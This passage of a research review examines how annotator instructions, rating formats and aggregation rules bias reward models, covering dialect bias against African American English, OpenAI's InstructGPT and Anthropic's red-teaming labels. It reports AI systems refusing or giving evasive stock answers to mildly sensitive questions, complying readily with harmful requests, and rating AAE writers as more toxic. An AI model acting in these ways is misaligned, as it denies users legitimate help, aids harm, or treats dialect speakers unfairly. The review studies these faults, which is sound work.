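All 17 reward models also scored responses in mainstream English higher than their AAE translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large difference. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAE in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault is a policy question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

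The evidence from text that people wrote is much less clear. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and mainstream versions, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and do not look like chatbot answers, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score. But the rule-based translations also have problems. AAE-speaking students had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3.01 out of 5, and one translated response contains "uploat" for "upload". A reward model might penalise that as a misspelling, regardless of how it scores real AAE. A control with the same number of non-dialect misspellings would help to show whether this happens.

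Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models in a different way. Each item had a reasoning question in mainstream English and in AAE, with the same correct answer. The measure was the difference in reward:

Δr = r(mainstream question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

For eight of the ten models, average scores differed between mainstream English and African American English (AAE), but the direction depended on the task. Pooled over the models, questions about algorithms scored higher in mainstream English (+0.43), while logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14) scored higher in AAE. These effects were all small. When Elle scored individual word pieces as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This difference may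 reflect formality or subject matter as much as dialect.

Another reason for caution about Δr is that the Bradley–Terry formula compares responses to the same prompt, so preference training does not fix how rewards for different prompts should compare. If a reward model's scores were 0.4 points lower for every response to an AAE question, the trained language model would behave the same. The deduction would matter if a developer filtered data by raw reward. Mire's comparison of mainstream and AAE responses to one prompt is more direct evidence of what a chatbot would learn.

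### Preference labels, pretraining or the base model

Preference labels could produce a dialect bias if annotators dislike AAE, or if they see so little of it that the reward model never learns to judge it. Mire and colleagues, again using Blodgett's detector, found little AAE in the preference datasets used to train the models they tested, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. They have no direct evidence that annotators rejected AAE responses.

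Pretraining is at least part of the explanation. Elle compared nine pretrained models before any preference training and found that all of them predicted AAE less well than matching mainstream text. The average gap in log probability was 0.56 per token (a word or word piece), so on average the models gave each token of AAE text a probability about 1.75 times lower. To rule out an effect of how the models divide up words, she split words into single characters, but the differences in the accuracy of their answers remained. A reward model built on such a model starts out handling AAE less well, even if every preference label is fair. Elle concludes that bias enters at every stage, but she trained no models, so the study cannot show which stage causes which differences.

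The "base model" of a reward model has usually had more than pretraining, because developers often start from a version that has already gone through instruction or preference tuning. In Elle's tests, AI2's reward models had an average Δr of +0.41 when built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when built on the instruction-tuned version. Labels from earlier tuning may therefore already influence the "base model".

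Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma and Llama using identical preference data, a design that could separate some of these causes. They tracked how highly each reward model scored words about personal achievement and words about relationships during training. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained even then. If dialect bias works the same way, it should also be largest at the start and differ between base models. Nobody seems to have tested this.

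Using AI annotators would not avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated writers of AAE as more toxic, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Only 121 of the 304 differences across all models and questions were statistically significant, but all 19 models rated AAE text as significantly less professional in tone. Preference labels from such models would carry a bias from pretraining into the reward model a second time.

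To separate the causes, researchers would need prompts with pairs of equally good responses, one written by speakers of African American English (AAE) and the other in mainstream English. AAE speakers and typical crowdworkers could separately label the same preference data, and researchers could train reward models on each set of labels, starting from several base models. If a bias changed with the labels, it would come from the annotators. If it was present before this training and changed with the base model instead, the new preference labels could not be the cause, and comparing the raw pretrained model with its tuned version would show whether earlier tuning was. Adding AAE examples with undisputed labels would test whether the reward models had seen too few. Finally, researchers would train language models on the rewards and have AAE speakers judge the answers.

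## Instructions to annotators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Toxicity annotators judge a text against one idea, however vague, but annotators who compare chatbot answers have to weigh several, such as whether an answer is useful, true and safe. Their instructions may specify which takes priority. Two papers describe the instructions behind early preference data at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows users' requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant trained from Anthropic's own language models. Both models are long obsolete, but both papers describe behaviour that the researchers blame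 on how they collected labels.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses by quality, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of six out of seven for the written answers. Candidates who often disagreed with the researchers were unlikely to be hired, so the researchers' views influenced the labels before anyone had read the guidelines.

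OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for the first stage of training. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers revised the instructions during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The paper's appendix includes an excerpt from the guidelines for the final evaluation of the models. Under these guidelines, a helpful response uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise instead of saying the matter is unclear. A harmless response causes no physical, psychological or social harm and gives no bad real-world advice. In borderline cases,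 annotators were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Early in the project, annotators had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful", which required too much guesswork about how a customer would use the response. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response contained sexual content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer consistently, but they leave out harms that nobody thought to list.

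### When helpfulness came first

When annotators labeled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for most tasks in the final evaluation, and Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had not trained for that order because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right level of caution depends on the application, and the model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests.

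Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a product description saying that a herbal tea cures migraines. Response A is a polished description that makes the claim. Response B describes the taste and ingredients and explains that it left out the claim because there is no good evidence for it. Under the training priority, an annotator should choose A because it does what the user asked.

Under the evaluation priority, the annotator should choose B. The guidelines allow an exception for a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes field such as medical advice. Response A is arguably much more helpful to the shopkeeper, but it makes a false medical claim, so the exception does not apply. If the user had only wanted to call the tea "the best in Wales", both priorities would probably have favoured the response that did so.

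Two groups of careful annotators could thus give the migraine prompt opposite labels, even if everyone within each group agreed. A reward model trained on the first group's labels would learn to score A above B, and one trained on the second group's would learn the reverse. It is hard to say how often this happened in OpenAI's data. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, which suggests that conflicts over harm were uncommon, but helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict on ordinary prompts too.

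InstructGPT's behaviour fits the training priority. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it readily follows instructions even when this could lead to harm. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

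However, this is weak evidence about the order of priorities. Training a model to follow instructions would probably make it better at following harmful ones unless the guidelines taught it to refuse. OpenAI did not report training a second InstructGPT on labels that put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which would have shown how much the order mattered.

InstructGPT also sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about what one does not know, and the reward model had learned to reward it too.

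Their explanation is plausible, and the base model did not hedge, at least in this example. But the researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the fault and did not count how often either model hedged. The same annotators also wrote the example answers for the first stage of training, so InstructGPT could have learned to hedge from those answers as well as from the rankings.

### What the agreement figures measure

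OpenAI also tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the annotators who trained it. It hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers. This group took no screening test and produced no training data. The table shows agreement within each group alongside the figure from Anthropic's project. The last column gives a rough Cohen's kappa, which assumes that annotators choose between two responses and would agree half the time by chance.

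| Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training annotators, with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's second group, with one another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's researchers, with crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time. Still, the training annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so its training data usually didn't show which ones were disputed.

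Annotators who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other more than those who had, by a margin larger than the reported uncertainty. The paper gives no reason. Perhaps screening for sensitivity to different groups' preferences selected people who noticed more to disagree about, or perhaps one group judged harder responses.

The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. OpenAI also split its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. This is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of individuals, but it provides little information about scheme bias, because annotators under the same instructions would share it.

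Anthropic's lower figure is not directly comparable. It measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect these comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. They also call the agreement poor. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

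### Why Anthropic left the terms open

Anthropic's annotators held their own conversations with a model. At each turn, the model gave two responses, and the annotator picked one and continued the conversation from it. In the helpfulness task, which was separate from the harmlessness task, annotators asked for advice or help with a piece of work and chose the more helpful and honest response.

Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They wanted to test whether the training method worked, and thought it would be most useful where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to write down. They also expected a large, varied dataset to be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They argued that researchers alone should not decide how a commercial chatbot ought to behave.

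The researchers did give the annotators some guidance. They told them that "lying isn't helpful", and those on the helpfulness task could read a longer page of advice with examples. According to the page, giving an exact price for flights from Dallas to Atlanta was "a terrible response", because the model had no access to current fares, while a good response admitted this and gave a rough estimate. The model was also supposed to politely refuse requests for help with something highly inappropriate. The researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack, so some of Anthropic's views entered the data informally.

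Contrary to the guidelines, annotators often preferred responses with links that did not work, even though the page included a warning that the model often invented websites. A model could learn from such labels that a link makes an answer better, whether or not the linked page exists. Annotators probably preferred these responses because the procedure gave them little reason to check each link.

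Anthropic's choice of annotators also affected whose intuitions counted. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic judged these workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's.

### From red-teaming to evasive answers

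The harmlessness data came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The annotators' instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". At each turn they chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from it. Anthropic wanted to see how far people could push the model. In early versions of the task, annotators had to provoke harmful responses and then choose the least harmful one, but some found this confusing and made mistakes.

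Bai and colleagues later concluded that the task had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. In outline, the labels led to evasive answers as follows:

1. An annotator asks for something harmful and marks the more harmful of two responses.
2. For training, the researchers treat the other response as the better one. A refusal therefore beats almost any response that complies.
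3. The reward model learns to score refusals highly. A model can earn this reward with "I can't answer that", as long as it recognises harmful requests.
4. Because each conversation continues from the worse response, the data contain few examples of a good way to handle a harmful request, such as explaining the objection or persuading the user to drop the idea.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the highest rewards, and it starts to give cautious stock answers to questions that are only slightly sensitive.

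The second and third steps can favour a bare refusal even if annotators never compare it with a better one. In an invented example, annotators judge a bare refusal less harmful than a compliant response 95% of the time. They judge a refusal with an explanation less harmful than the compliant response 90% of the time, because the explanation occasionally mentions something harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bare refusal's reward exceeds the compliant response's by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94 points, and the explained refusal's exceeds it by ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20 points. The reward model would then give the bare refusal a σ(0.74), or roughly 68%, chance of beating the explained one. Most users would surely find the explained refusal more useful, but the annotators judged only harm.

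Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper's later models still showed traces of the problem. When asked whether one skin colour is better than another, one model replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion, although a plain "no" would have been harmless and more helpful.

Bai and colleagues support their account with the reward scores. During training, the language model's scores on harmful prompts rose to the top of the range found in the red-teaming data, while its scores on ordinary prompts stayed within the usual range for the helpfulness data. They conclude that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The two sets of labels also conflicted, since a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance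 at predicting the harmlessness labels, and vice versa.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They found that changing the balance between the two aims could produce either extremely evasive models or models that nearly always engaged with a sensitive question. Pretraining is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the red-teaming labels were not the whole cause either, because the same kind of labels did more or less damage depending on their weight in training.

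Bai and colleagues planned to collect data in which annotators choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst, but the paper does not compare models trained on the two kinds of label. It also does not report how often the models gave evasive answers before and after the partial fix. The account is convincing because each step follows from the design of the task and the models behaved as one would expect, but it is still the developers' own diagnosis.

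Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) assign the blame somewhat differently in *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper that replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI annotator. They write that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. In the red-teaming task, however, the crowdworkers only picked the more harmful response. The researchers turned that choice into a reward for the other response, and an annotator who disliked evasive answers had no way to say so.

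When Anthropic compared its models for the later *Constitutional AI* paper, it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. According to the paper, this is why the older assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless did not score much better on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. An extra sentence in the instructions could therefore change how harmless a model appeared, without any change to the model.

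OpenAI's early models complied too readily, while Anthropic's refused too much. Each fault matches the labels used to train the models. But the companies also used different base models, prompts and training methods, so this contrast cannot show how much the instructions to annotators contributed.

### Whether annotators mean the same thing by "helpful"

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) borrows the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It refers to a word with no fixed meaning, which different groups can support because each gives it its own meaning. The paper's main example is "alignment", the usual name for making AI systems behave as people want. Almost nobody objects to aligning a model with human values, but developers cannot collect labels until they have decided which values to include and who interprets them.

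The same argument applies to "helpful" when developers leave it undefined. Suppose a user writes that a colleague got the promotion the user had hoped for. One annotator may think a helpful response offers sympathy, and another may think it suggests what to do before the next round. Both would report choosing the more helpful response, and the dataset would record their choices as answers to the same question. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in its longer instructions, telling annotators that help might mean empathy in a difficult personal situation, but that someone with a practical question usually wants a concise answer.

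Kirk and colleagues classify datasets by whether annotators judged particular qualities, such as honesty, or just chose the better response, and by whether the instructions defined their terms or left them to annotators. They place Anthropic's data among the datasets that used named but undefined qualities. This fairly describes what Anthropic's researchers said they were doing, but the flight prices and the advice on Slack show that annotators got more guidance on the helpfulness task than the classification suggests.

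Undefined terms do not always cause disagreement. Few people need a definition to judge which response is longer, and Kirk and colleagues expect most annotators to agree, without being told, that a model should not try to harm people. They expect more disagreement about borderline cases. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show how much of the disagreement in any dataset comes from annotators interpreting terms differently. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate could also reflect careless work, or pairs of responses that were nearly equal in quality.

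Defenders of loose instructions can reply that such instructions capture what people want better than a company's rules do. Rules can only cover what their writers thought of, and a person may recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Kirk and colleagues partly agree, since a broad question can reveal important qualities that a developer had not anticipated. They don't favour either approach, but want developers to state which one they have chosen.

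The reply is stronger as a defence of loose instructions in general than of the early datasets that used them. If the aim is to learn what people want, it matters who is asked. Kirk and colleagues object that some widely used datasets, including Anthropic's, let annotators decide what the terms meant without accounting for who those annotators were. Twenty or so prolific workers, all in the United States or hired through a freelance website, are a poor sample of a chatbot's users. A loose instruction then replaces the company's definition with the habits of a small group that the company selected. It may also be harder to criticise, because there is no written rule.

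Detailed guidelines have the opposite weakness, because they can produce agreement that doesn't reflect what users want. OpenAI's annotators might agree, for instance, because they all followed the same rule about hedging, even if users would have preferred a direct answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their annotators, their customers and themselves, and that the effect of different instructions on the labels, and through them on the model, needed more study.

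Researchers could test this reply by giving the same pairs of responses to two groups of annotators, one with a loose question and the other with detailed rules. They would also ask the users who wrote the prompts which response they preferred. The better scheme would be the one whose labels predicted the users' choices more accurately. OpenAI's annotators could not make this check, because they saw only the prompt and had to guess what its author wanted. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, but they were paid for the task and may not have needed the answers.

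### What developers disclose about their guidelines

Both papers disclosed a good deal by the standards of the field, but neither supplied everything needed to trace a bias. The guidelines printed in the InstructGPT paper are for the final evaluation, and they reverse the order of priorities in the training instructions. Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness data, promised to release the harmlessness data, and printed the basic instructions for both tasks along with excerpts from the longer advice. They left out the guidance they gave annotators on Slack, except for one message in the appendix.

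Other developers also published instructions in this period. Kirk and colleagues cite detailed definitions of safety and quality for Google's LaMDA chatbot, and guidelines that OpenAI gave to reviewers on how ChatGPT should handle political controversy. But Bai and colleagues complained in 2022 that private companies made decisions about such data "in an opaque manner", and that researchers did not usually release it. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a public preference dataset and involve more people in its design.

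Disclosure appears to have declined since then, judging by the analysis that Xu, Santosh and Plank cite. That analysis covers the annotators and their training more than the text of their guidelines, and a company could disclose either without the other. But outsiders who can read a guideline still cannot tell how annotators learned to apply it without information about the training.

Publishing the labels alone would not solve the problem. *Constitutional AI* points out that nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and work out what they add up to. In Anthropic's case, a reader would also need to know that annotators had picked the more harmful response. A public document about how a model should behave would not be enough either, because annotators may have worked from other instructions or an earlier version. To check whether an instruction had biased a model, outsiders would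 need the guidelines in force when each batch of labels was made, the exact question annotators saw, and a record of how the developer turned the answers into rewards.

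## Rating scales, comparisons and rules for combining labels

OpenAI's annotators ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, while Anthropic's chose between two. Either company could instead have asked annotators to score each response. After writing the guidelines, a developer still has to choose the form of the question, the number of points on any scale, and the rule that turns several answers into one label. These choices can also bias the labels, in ways that nobody would notice by reading the guidelines.

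### Rating one response or comparing two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. In the rating task, annotators scored the quality of one response at a time from 1 to 7. In the comparison task, they picked the better of two responses to the same instruction or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether the two methods agreed. They did this for 500 pairs judged by human annotators and about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model.

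| Result of the two methods | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs. In most of these cases only one method produced a winner, which is not a contradiction, since a person may rate two good answers 6 and still prefer one on seeing them together. But when both methods produced a winner, they chose different winners in about a third of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Treating the two methods as two annotators gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for the model.

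Thirteen people did the ratings and another 13 did the comparisons, so the human result partly reflects differences between the two groups, which would have disagreed somewhat even on the same task. In the comparison task, a fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one of the two was a tie.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, but its ties are hard to interpret. The prompt required it to pick a winner, so the researchers asked twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This happened in 47% of pairs, and many of these ties may reflect the order of the responses rather than their quality.

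In a further test, annotators saw both responses together but scored each from 1 to 7. The results disagreed with the scores for responses shown alone in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same, seeing the responses side by side may explain some of the difference, but annotators might also have changed some scores if they had just repeated the task.

The annotators' explanations suggest that those who compared responses looked for different things from those who rated them separately. In one case, those who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

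### When the evaluation method changes the winner

To see whether the format affects a model's behaviour, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They rescaled each rating to a number a between 0 and 1, and trained the first reward model to minimise

loss = [σ(r) − a]²

where r is the reward for the response. The second used the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives

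loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This formula cannot use ties, so the researchers dropped every pair that the model had called equal.

Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Human judges evaluated these responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. The table shows the gains over Alpaca alone, in percentage points, for both ways of judging.

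| Judges' method | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating each answer | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked clearly better when judges compared answers and about equally good when they rated them. The researchers go further and conclude that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained with the same method. The first row fits that conclusion, but the gap in the second is only 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553. Even so, a developer who ran only one of these evaluations might draw the wrong conclusion about which labels to collect.

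Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because both reward models chose from the responses of the same language model. The two used different loss functions, but when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, the evaluation method still affected which reward model looked better. This is evidence that the form of the question put to annotators can affect a system's answers, although the training labels came from an AI annotator.

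### The same annotators in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided the problem of separate groups by having the same 33 graduate students do both tasks. The study used 720 conversations from Anthropic's preference data, each with two possible responses. In one task, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. Two students labelled each item, and the guidelines deliberately left "quality" undefined.

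Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings in this study, although developers often prefer them because they expect them to be more reliable. Weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons.

The students' answers also changed with the format. Their ratings and comparisons implied the same preference 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time, close to the 14% for people in the Alpaca study. The rest involved ties. On the full data, however, students agreed with themselves across formats (a kappa of 0.50) more than two students agreed within one format (0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons), so changing the annotator affected the answers more than changing the format. Nobody repeated the same task, so some of the 12% may be students changing their minds.

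The two formats also produced disagreement about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, as they were for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item.

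That may be too strong, because two labels are a poor measure of how ambiguous an item is. Even if some items were ambiguous in both formats, two annotators would often agree on them in one format and disagree in the other by chance. If the sets were unrelated, the overlap would be roughly 0.11, so the items themselves seem to play some part. Either way, when a developer discards disputed items, the format partly determines which ones are removed.

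The choice of annotator made a larger difference when the annotators were language models. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the response that was easier for a model to predict as its preferred one. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a kappa above 0.8, and the items they disagreed on had little overlap with the items people disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not train a model on any of these labels.

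### How a scale enters the loss

An annotator's degree of preference affects training only if the developer turns it into a number. Meta did this for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. Annotators picked the better of two responses and said how much better it was, in four steps from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model's loss includes a margin m, which is larger when the annotator reports a bigger difference:

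loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Suppose an annotator prefers B, the long answer about boiling eggs, and the reward model currently scores it one point above A. If the margin is 0, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator calls B significantly better and the margin is 2 (an invented figure), σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The gradient pushing the two rewards apart has size one minus the σ value, so it rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

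The margin also changes the reward gap that training aims for when annotators disagree. If three-quarters of them prefer B and there is no margin, the average loss is lowest when B's reward is 1.10 points higher than A's. With the same split, if every annotator, including those who chose A, calls the difference significant, the best gap is about 2.71 points. In the opening example, a gap of 1.10 raised B's share from 20% to 43%. A gap of 2.71 would raise it to 79%.

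Developers decide how much weight a label such as "significantly better" carries in training, and they do the same for answers on a rating scale. For one of their training methods, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, turned answers to the claim that a response was toxic into rewards of 1.0 for "strongly disagree", 0.8 for "disagree", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.2 for "agree" and 0 for "strongly agree". Moving from "neutral" to "disagree" therefore raised the reward by 0.3, and moving from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" raised it by 0.2, although no participant had said that the first step should count for more.

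### Five, three and two points

Ali and colleagues trained models on human ratings, varying the rating scale and the rule for combining the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each judged five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 prompt-response pairs had an average of 3.1 raters each. On a five-point scale, raters of the same pair disagreed about 85% of the time.

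The researchers selected prompts by searching existing datasets for words related to gender. They generated the responses with an "uncensored" open model, which lacked the usual safety training, and sometimes instructed it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone who believes in patriarchy. The ratings therefore cover a narrow and unusually hostile sample of chatbot text.

The researchers used the ratings to train seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the tests of scales and combining rules, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

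| Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

The reduction with five points was 22% larger than with two. The paper describes the other differences between scales as marginal.

However, the participants saw only the five-point scale. To make the three-point version, the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". For the two-point version, they also dropped the neutral answers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding information after people have given it. People who see only two buttons might answer differently, as annotators of hate speech did when Kern and colleagues changed the screen layout.

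Merging the answers may also have reduced the amount of training data. DPO needs pairs in which raters scored one response better than the other. Two responses rated "agree" and "strongly agree" for toxicity differ on the five-point scale but tie on the coarser ones. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each scale produced, so the five-point scale's advantage could come from finer judgements, more data or both.

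### Averages, votes and single raters

The results for combining ratings differ more. Ali and colleagues do not give the sizes of these training sets either, but the paper's totals allow a rough estimate of how many toxicity labels each rule leaves.

| Rule | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
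| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 260 | −0.039 |

The paper emphasises that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote, and infers that disagreement contains a useful signal. But keeping all the ratings also left about three times as many labels. With one rater, the labels are a sample of about a third of the same individual opinions, and the effect fell from −0.242 to −0.146. This drop is slightly larger than the gap between keeping everything and taking a majority vote, so the number of labels could explain that gap by itself. The poor result for unanimous items is even less surprising, since that rule discards about 85% of the data.

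Comparing averaging with majority voting provides better evidence that the rule matters. Both leave one label per item, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158. Averaging also keeps some information that a vote loses. If two raters are neutral about whether a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees that it is, the majority label is "neutral", but the average rounds to "agree". Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two rules may produce different numbers of ties and therefore of training pairs.

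To test this, the researchers could draw random subsets so that each rule supplied the same number of training pairs. They could also repeat the majority-vote data until the model had trained for as many steps as it did with all the ratings. If keeping all the ratings still worked better, the likely reason would be the disagreement among them.

The training algorithm also made a large difference. When Ali and colleagues trained on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used the numerical rewards described above, lowered it by only 0.020. The same biased labels could therefore have a large effect on one developer's model and almost none on another's.

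### Raters from different groups

The participants' backgrounds affected some of their ratings. The percentages below are differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, adjusted for the participants' other characteristics.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity 28% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
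| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness 41% lower |

There were no significant differences between Americans and Germans.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models, but they were modest. The toxicity gap, for example, was about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity from training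 on everyone's ratings.

Because the groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, this is better evidence of transfer than the tests of scales and combining rules. However, it is evidence about who labelled the data, not about the form of the question. Some of the numbers were also small. The 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

The results for emotional awareness also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores it. Black participants had rated the original responses higher than White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Training on more generous ratings may change a model less. GPT-4o-mini's standards may also be closer to those of the White participants. In that case, Black participants might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings, but the study did not ask them.

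### Whether less toxicity means better labels

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two human experts' judgements on 50 responses and report 85% agreement. This reasonably supports using the model to detect toxic text, but the sample is small. The agreement also doesn't show that the model could reliably distinguish between schemes whose average effects differ by 0.02.

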